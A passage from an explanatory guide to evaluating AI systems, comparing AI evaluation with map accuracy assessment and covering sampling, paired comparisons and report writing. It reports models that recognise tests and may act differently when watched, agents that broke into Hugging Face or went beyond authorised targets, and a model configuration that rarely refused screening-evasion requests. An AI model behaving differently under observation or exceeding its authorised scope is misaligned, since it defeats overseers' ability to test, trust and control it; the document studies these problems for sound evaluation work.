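Private items are another protection. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the outcomes. The drawback is that the sample is small.

### New versions

Tyukavina and colleagues recommend updating the accuracy assessment whenever map-makers release a new version. Evaluations of AI systems need updating more often, because developers change the systems more often and a change can remove a behaviour that users relied on.

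SecureBio found such a change. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had refused requests about evading screening when SecureBio tested it without separate safety filters. The first configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio received, on 26 October 2026, rarely refused them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated configuration that refused every request. The public release followed on 17 November. Results from the first GPT-6.2 configuration would have been wrong for the updated one, although both had the same name.

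An evaluation report should therefore identify the exact version of the system, its instructions, tools and settings, and the dates of the test. Before switching to a new version, the company can run it on the old sample, using the sample's original weights. But that wouldn't detect changes in the company's reports, such as those that follow the opening of a new factory.

Officers could detect these by reading 30 randomly chosen unmarked reports each month and treating the months as strata. That would give 360 readings a year, more than the 200 in the original sample. A single month's sample would reveal only a drastic change, since 30 reports would contain about one missed incident at the current rate of 4%.

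### When the system notices the test

The comparison with maps is weakest here, because an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test, whereas a forest doesn't change when someone surveys it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, notes that the error can go in either direction. A model may behave better during a test because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

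Recent models often recognise tests. System cards, the documents that developers publish about new models, usually report how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Such counts are a minimum because, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, a model may notice a test and not mention it.

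The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers made models more or less aware of a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes work by Anthropic in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness sometimes made harmful actions more likely. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little change in reasoning models' behaviour when the models said they were being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) because the model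 seemed to recognise the evaluation.

A calculation shows how much could be at stake. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of tests, and never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 40% of them, it breaks the rule in 1.7% of the others. If it recognises 90%, the figure is 10%, and that could also be the rate in real use. With *o* for the observed rate and *g* for the share of tests that the model recognises, the rate in the remaining tests is:

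*o*/(1 − *g*)

The evaluator can't simply use this formula to correct her result, because she knows only a minimum for *g*. The tests that the model fails to recognise may also offer less temptation than the obvious ones.

Developers can also train towards a test, on purpose or by accident. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement on the test, but readers need to know how closely the test resembles the tasks used in training before they expect a similar improvement elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's system card discusses this resemblance and how evaluation awareness limits the results.

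Evaluators can reduce the problem by making tests more like real work. Realistic tasks are harder for a model to identify as tests, though nobody can be sure that it hasn't done so. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, in which the new model produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

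Sampling work that the system has already done is safer. The company's system escalated or ignored its 10,000 reports before anyone chose the 400 for checking, so there was no special test for it to detect. This can't be done before release, and it wouldn't help if the system behaved well only because any decision might be checked.

A report on a pre-release test can still state that the model broke the rule in 1% of these tests, and how often it showed signs of recognising them. But it can't present the 1% as a rate for real use without further evidence. Success on a test of ability supports a firmer claim. If the model solves a hard problem it hasn't seen before, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may have an ability it didn't use.

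### Changes that never happened

People often measure change by laying a new map over an old one and counting the pixels with different labels. This can produce a lot of false change. Suppose the land has not changed, and each map has two classes and mislabels a random 20% of its pixels. The maps agree where both are right (64% of pixels) or both are wrong (4%). They disagree on the remaining 32%, all of which looks like change.

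More accurate maps reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 2% of the land has changed and each map is 95% accurate, the maps will differ on about 11% of pixels, and more than four-fifths of those differences will be false. Two maps made in the same way may share many of their mistakes, which leaves fewer false differences.

Map-makers therefore need to assess change as a class of its own, with reference labels for both dates. Stehman and Foody suggest starting with an error matrix for "change" and "no change". A matrix of every possible transition would often be too large. A map with 8 classes has 64 combinations of old and new class, so the matrix would have 4,096 cells. They suggest reporting broader groups of transitions instead, such as all land that became urban.

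An evaluator who compares two versions of an AI system can make the same mistake. If each version gets 80% of yes-or-no decisions right and their errors are independent, 32% of the decisions will differ even though accuracy hasn't changed. Counting these differences shows how consistent the versions are with each other, not whether the new one is better.

### The same cases and the same definitions

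Comparing accuracy figures from separate reports is also risky, because the reports may use different cases or definitions. One map might count land as forest if trees cover 10% of it, and another only if they cover 30%. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend scoring both maps on one probability sample with a common set of classes. They describe researchers who compared three maps using reference data collected for one global map, after translating the labels into each map's classes.

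AI evaluators also need to give both systems the same tools, number of attempts and limits on time or cost, unless the difference is part of what they want to compare. In OpenAI's results for OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Reporting the times lets readers see that the newer model was faster as well as more accurate. The grader should treat both systems alike, because reference labels can favour one of them.

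Using the same cases has a statistical advantage too. Suppose systems A and B answer the same 400 randomly chosen items:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 280 | 40 | 320 |
| A wrong | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 304 | 96 | 400 |

A is right on 80% of items and B on 76%, a difference of 4.0 points. Items that both systems get right or both get wrong add nothing to that difference. It depends only on the 40 items that A alone got right and the 24 that B alone got right. With *a* and *b* for those two numbers and *n* for the number of items, the standard error is:

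√[ *a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²/*n* ] / *n*

This gives 2.0 points, so the 95% margin is about 3.9 and the interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9. An evaluator who treated the results as two separate samples would get a margin of about 5.7 points and conclude that the systems might be equally good. She would need two separate samples of about 865 items each to match the precision of the 400 shared ones. Checking whether the two systems' own intervals overlap would mislead her in the same way, because they do overlap here, at 76 to 84% for A and 72 to 80% for B.

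Stehman and Foody recommend a method that accounts for shared cases, such as the formula above or McNemar's test. McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 24 if each of the 64 items were equally likely to favour either system. That probability is about 5% by the usual approximation and 6% by an exact calculation. The evidence that A is better is therefore borderline, and the evaluator should report the interval rather than conclude that A is better.

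Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good, because the sample may be too small. To show equivalence, the evaluator first decides how large a difference would matter, then checks that the whole interval for the difference lies within that limit. Suppose the company would switch to a cheaper system if its accuracy were within 2 points of the current one. An estimated difference of 0.5 points would meet that condition with a margin of 1.2 points, but not with a margin of 4. If the systems differ on 16% of items, as A and B do, getting a margin of 1 point takes about 6,100 items. A very large sample, however, can make a trivial difference statistically significant.

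When expert labels are expensive, the company can run both systems on every report and ask the officers to judge only reports on which the systems disagree. Suppose the systems disagree about escalating 600 of the 10,000 reports, so exactly one of them is right on each of the 600. If officers read a random 200 of these and side with system A on 130, A's lead in overall accuracy is 6% × (65% − 35%), or 1.8 points, with a margin of error of 0.8 points. This comparison is precise for 200 readings, but it doesn't show how accurate either system is, because both may miss the same incidents. It also counts a missed incident and a false alarm equally, so the officers should record how many of each they find.

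The result of a comparison applies only to cases like those tested. Stehman and Foody want researchers to compare mapping methods at more than one test site if they intend to draw a general conclusion. If system A beats system B on one company's incident reports, a hospital should test both on its own reports before choosing one.

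## Writing the report

The evaluator now has to write up the company's results for managers who may read only the first page. That page should give the figure the decision depends on. The rest should describe the method fully enough for a sceptical reader to check it.

### What a map-maker should report

Tyukavina and colleagues' protocol includes three tables of details to publish, one for each part of an assessment. Most of them carry over to AI evaluations:

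| Part | Land-cover map | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling design | The sampling unit, the population and its size, the selection method, the strata and the reason for each one's sample size, any clusters | What counts as a case, the population and the list of cases, the selection method, the strata and their sample sizes, any related items or repeated runs |
| Response design | Sources and dates of the reference data, the interpreters' training, the labelling rules, independence from the map, quality checks, the label for each place | What the graders read, their expertise, the marking criteria, whether they saw the system's answers, how often they agreed, the verdict on each case |
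| Analysis | The error matrix in shares of area, overall accuracy, user's and producer's accuracy for every class, standard errors for all of these, the formulas | The same, in shares of cases |

The protocol grades the quality of reference labels on three levels. Labels get the lowest grade if nobody checked them and there is no evidence that they are better than the map. The highest grade requires systematic checks, better data than the map-maker had and a better way of labelling. The company's labels would get the middle grade, because three officers judged every report but read the same text as the system and didn't visit the sites.

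Tyukavina and colleagues let authors withhold the labels of individual places if they plan to test several organisations' maps on the same places and want to keep the labels out of training data. Authors who do this must state the reason prominently and publish other evidence of quality, such as how often interpreters agreed. AI evaluators who keep test items private to prevent contamination could follow the same rule.

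### Validation stages

CEOS also sorts satellite products into five stages, numbered 0 to 4, according to how well someone has checked them. The right-hand column suggests an equivalent for AI:

| Stage | Satellite product | Claim about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has assessed its accuracy | Nobody has tested the claim |
| 1 | Someone has compared it with reference data at a few places, typically fewer than 30 | Someone has tried a few cases |
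| 2 | The comparison covers more places, and a peer-reviewed journal has published the results | An evaluator has tested a larger random sample and published the results |
| 3 | The assessment also follows agreed good practice and quantifies the errors | The evaluator also follows an agreed standard and gives margins of error |
| 4 | The assessors repeat the work for new versions or new years | The evaluator repeats the test for new versions |

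For land-cover maps, Tyukavina and colleagues interpret stages 2 and 3 as requiring a probability sample, and they recommend stage 3 for every new global map. The threshold of 30 places is low, because with 30 randomly chosen cases and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 14 points.

CEOS lists land cover at stage 4, the highest stage that at least one product has reached. Tyukavina and colleagues say that stage 4 is not yet common practice, so the listing could wrongly suggest that assessors routinely update their work on land-cover maps. AI developers could create the same confusion by giving one stage to a whole system. For example, the company's system has been through most of stage 3 for escalation, although the company hasn't published the results. It is still at stage 0 for naming the cause of an incident.

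### How much to spend

The protocol's summary gives a figure of at least 30% of the budget for validation, while its main text cites the 2006 guidelines, which suggested at least a third. This money should be separate from the budget for training data.

At $20 per reading, the panel's three readings of 400 reports cost the company $24,000. That is 30% of the budget if the whole project costs $80,000, but 2.4% if it costs $1 million. Neither percentage shows whether 400 reports were enough. Testing the 0.5% target for unmarked reports takes about 600 of them, and having the panel read those would cost $36,000, whatever the system cost to build.

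An evaluator should therefore work out the cost from the decision, as the company could have done here. A fixed percentage is still useful at the start of a project, because it reserves money before the developers spend it all on the system. The company also needs money for later checks. Having one officer read 30 unmarked reports a month would cost $7,200 a year. Tyukavina and colleagues say the lack of dedicated funding is a major obstacle to updating map assessments.

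### How often authors follow the advice

Morales-Barquero, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trends in Remote Sensing Accuracy Assessment Approaches*, examined 282 mapping papers published between 1998 and 2017. They drew 225 at random from the eligible papers they found, rejected three, and added 60 papers on seabed mapping from an earlier review. They counted an assessment as reproducible if the paper included a complete error matrix, used a probability sample and described the reference data adequately. Only 32% met all three conditions.

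Just 56% included an error matrix. To choose test locations, 54% used a probability sample and 31% used another method, while 11% gave too little detail to tell. Only 14% gave overall accuracy with any measure of its uncertainty, and 11% gave no accuracy figure.

Average reported accuracy was almost the same whether or not the assessment was reproducible, so a reader can't tell from the figure whether the authors measured accuracy well.

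AI benchmarks do worse on sampling. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 articles mentioned earlier, covers benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 17.1% used random sampling for at least some of their items, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

| | Mapping papers, 1998–2017 | AI benchmark articles, 2018–2024 |
|---|---|---|
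| Random selection of test cases | 54% | 17% |
| Some measure of uncertainty | 14% | 16% |

The comparison is rough because the two reviews used different definitions. The mapping figure for uncertainty counts only papers that gave it for overall accuracy. The benchmark reviewers also disagreed fairly often, and on 46 articles that two of them classified, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the two fields differ greatly in how often they use random sampling, and both seldom report uncertainty.

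The benchmark review also found that 40.7% of the articles scored answers only by exact match, where an answer is right only if it is identical to the key. This works well for dates and sites, and it can work for yes-or-no judgements if experts wrote the key, so a benchmark that relies on it isn't necessarily bad. But exact matching can't assess the reasoning in an incident analysis or the quality of a research proposal.

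The mapping papers show that publishing guidance isn't enough. Stehman and Czaplewski set out the three parts of an assessment in 1998, the first year the review covers, and most of the papers still fell short. Half of those published from 2012 onwards reported kappa, although "Death to Kappa" had appeared in 2011. Some habits did improve, and in the last ten years of the period an average of 72% of papers a year included an error matrix. The most detailed guidance came later, so the review can't show whether it helped. But in 2025, Tyukavina and colleagues still complained that authors often leave out standard errors.

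Map-makers have begun to attach consequences to the guidance. CEOS volunteers keep a public list of maps validated to at least stage 2, and they can leave out a map if its sampling is flawed or its validation is poorly described. Companies that buy AI systems could similarly require a complete evaluation report before they sign a contract.

### Standards for AI evaluation reports

Several organisations have published guidance on AI evaluations, but much of it is voluntary or still in draft. The guidance covers how to run a test more fully than how to use the result to make a decision.

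NIST released its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the guide's three parts covers analysing and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, NIST asks evaluators in the draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. NIST wrote the guide mainly for technical staff but also invited comments from people who use evaluation reports when buying AI systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents to point out the gap between benchmark results and performance in real use.

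The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide on a test's purpose before they run it and to state that purpose in the report. For example, an employer who worries about missing strong job candidates needs high producer's accuracy, while one who wants to filter out unqualified applicants needs high user's accuracy. Evaluators who adjust the test as they go should record each change and its effect on the results.

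The network's guide is looser on sampling than the mapping protocol. It advises evaluators to choose benchmarks with enough varied items, but doesn't advise them to draw a probability sample of the cases that matter to the reader. This is understandable, because the guide is for evaluators who use existing benchmarks. For reference labels, it recommends inspecting test items by hand where possible and checking automatic marks against marks given by people. The interpretation of results is outside its scope.

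STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to disclose what they tested, how they tested it and how the results informed their decisions. It comes with a three-page reporting template.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has broader requirements. According to the network, evaluations must be reproducible and show both internal and external validity. Internal validity means the test supports a conclusion about the cases tested, and external validity means the conclusion also holds in real use. A high score therefore wouldn't be enough if nobody had compared the benchmark with real work.

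Two later drafts from NIST cover other kinds of evaluation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), released in August, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November and is open for comment until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it, for example when they have only internet search.

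In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry ministry (ISED) proposes disclosure principles for developers, outside testers, government agencies and independent researchers. The principles are meant to help readers interpret results consistently, whoever produced them.

### Test scores and release decisions

No single score can settle whether to release an AI model, so the decision takes judgement. A good system card reports the scores and the decision separately, so that a reader can accept the scores and still dispute the decision.

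When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said it hadn't determined whether the model had reached that threshold. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not for this one, so it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Someone who thought this too cautious, or not cautious enough, could dispute the reasoning while accepting all the test results.

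The 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra also has to connect a score to a judgement. The model scored perfectly in OpenAI's test of whether it stays within an authorised target, but that doesn't show that it will do so in real work, and the card discusses the test's limits. Printing the score under the heading "The model respects its limits" and leaving that discussion for an appendix would mislead readers.

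The card should also identify the configuration that produced each score. SecureBio's results for the updated configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra help readers judge whether that configuration was fit for release, while its results for the earlier configuration mainly show what the developer had to fix.

### A one-page template

The company can put its main results on one page. Suppose the three officers agreed unanimously on 137 of the 200 marked reports and 186 of the 200 unmarked ones. Suppose also that staff kept no record of how they chose the documents for the check in which they found 98% of fields correct.

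The page for the manager who has to decide whether officers can stop reading unmarked reports would look like this:

| Entry | The company's report |
|---|---|
| Decision | Can officers stop reading the reports that the system leaves unmarked? |
| Recommendation | No. The system misses too many reports that deserve an investigation. |
| Judgement tested: does a report deserve an investigation? | The system finds 48% of the reports that do, plus or minus 17 points. It misses about 380 a year (95% interval: 120 to 640). |
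| Result needed | Fewer than 0.5% of unmarked reports deserve an investigation. The estimate is 4%, plus or minus 2.7 points. The company calculated the 0.5% after the test. |
| Checkable results, which do not measure judgement | 98% of extracted fields match the original documents. There is no margin of error, because staff did not record how they chose the documents. |
| Population | The 10,000 reports in the company's database for this year |
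| Sample | 200 of the 500 marked reports and 200 of the 9,500 unmarked ones, drawn at random and weighted |
| Reference labels | The majority verdict of three safety officers, who read the original reports without seeing the system's decisions. They were unanimous on 137 marked and 186 unmarked reports. |
| Error matrix, as shares of all reports | Marked: 3.5% deserved an investigation and 1.5% did not. Unmarked: 3.8% deserved one and 91.2% did not. Overall accuracy: 94.7%, plus or minus 2.6 points. |
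| Exclusions | None. The officers judged all 400 reports. |
| System tested | Version 1.3, with the developer's standard instructions, January to December |
| Not assessed | Likely causes of incidents; individual sites; next year's reports; later versions; mistakes in the officers' verdicts; how many of these reports one officer working alone would catch |

The judgement comes before the checkable results because readers tend to remember the first number they see. The 98% stays in the report because it is useful to anyone searching the extracted dates and sites, but it is labelled for that use only. Overall accuracy goes in the same row as the matrix, where readers can see that it comes mostly from ordinary reports.

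The manager deciding whether to investigate the marked reports needs a different page. It would use the same sample and matrix, but begin with the share of marked reports that deserve an investigation, 70%, and compare it with the 20% needed to break even. If one page covered both decisions, each manager would have to work out which figure to use.

The evaluator should fill in the row for the judgement even if nobody has tested it. Before the officers read any reports, the entry would have been "not assessed", and the recommendation would have been to keep reading the unmarked reports until someone tested the system. Without that row, the 98% would have been the first number on the page.

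"Not assessed" is different from "no errors found". If the officers had read 200 unmarked reports and found nothing serious, the evaluator should have reported that result and the highest error rate consistent with it, about 1.5% at 95% confidence.

The last item under "not assessed" could matter a lot, because one tired officer reading all day might not find many more than the 48% the system found. If so, the company should worry about its current process as well as the AI system. In a list of open questions about evaluation, NIST notes that many evaluations lack a human or other non-AI baseline.

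### Headlines

Many people will see only the headline or a sentence that someone has copied into an email. The evaluator should therefore write that sentence herself and make sure that it is accurate without the rest of the report:

| Misleading headline | Corrected headline |
|---|---|
| AI system reads incident reports with 98% accuracy | AI system misses about half of the reports that need investigating |
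| Random sample shows that AI screening is 95% accurate | AI screening misses about 380 reports a year that need investigating |
| 12% of the chatbot's answers are unsound | Expert checks suggest that 11 to 16% of the chatbot's answers are unsound |

The numbers in the misleading headlines were all calculated correctly, but the 98% covers only extracted fields, the 95% comes mostly from ordinary reports, and the 12% includes only what an automatic grader flagged.

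A headline can also be misleadingly harsh. "AI system fails safety test" would omit that 70% of the reports the system marks deserve an investigation, which makes it well worth using for the first decision.

### When readers want one number

Managers often say that they have no time for a matrix and need a single number. The evaluator can usually give them one, as long as she chooses one that suits the decision. The manager who is thinking of ending the manual reading needs to know that the system misses about 380 reports a year. Overall accuracy, kappa and F1 would not help him decide.

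She could also combine the errors with their costs. At the costs in the earlier example, leaving the unmarked reports unread would mean a net loss of about $1.3 million a year ($0.3 million to $2.4 million, given the 95% interval for missed reports). This is probably the most useful number for that manager. The evaluator should state next to it the assumption that each investigation prevents $5,000 of losses.

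A single number is harder to find for a general-purpose model, because its users make many different decisions. A developer can still publish an average for people who want a rough ranking of models. A hospital choosing a system to draft letters should look for results on that task and, if there are none, treat the model as untested for it.

The evaluator should agree on the headline figure with the managers before the test, as with the target. If she later decides another figure would be better, she can report both and explain why she changed her mind.

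### Whether margins of error reduce trust

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a number was presented as uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came from describing the uncertainty in words, such as saying that a figure could be somewhat higher or lower, rather than giving a numerical range. These findings are relevant to evaluators who worry that a margin of error will make readers trust a result less.

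Those experiments used news topics such as immigration and global warming, so the results may not apply to managers reading about an AI system they have paid for. Still, they are a reason for evaluators to write "120 to 640 missed reports" instead of "there is some uncertainty about this figure".

A small loss of trust may also be justified. The company's 48% comes from a sample with only eight missed reports, so a manager who treats it as exact trusts it too much. Suppose next year's test, with a sample of the same size, gives 60%. The margin for the difference between the two years would be about 24 points, so the 12-point rise could easily be chance, but without the margins it would look like a clear improvement.

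The evaluator should also explain that the 17-point margin covers chance variation in which reports the company drew. It doesn't cover mistakes by the officers or changes in next year's reports, and a reader who assumes it does will be too confident.

Readers can use a range more easily if the evaluator tells them whether it affects the decision. For the unmarked reports it doesn't, because stopping the manual reading would lose money at either end of the interval, so a manager can decide to continue it. But if he had planned to keep the system only if it found at least half of the reports that deserve an investigation, the interval of 31 to 65% would leave the decision open. The evaluator should then tell him that the sample is too small to decide, and that having the panel read the 600 extra unmarked reports needed to halve the margin would cost $36,000.
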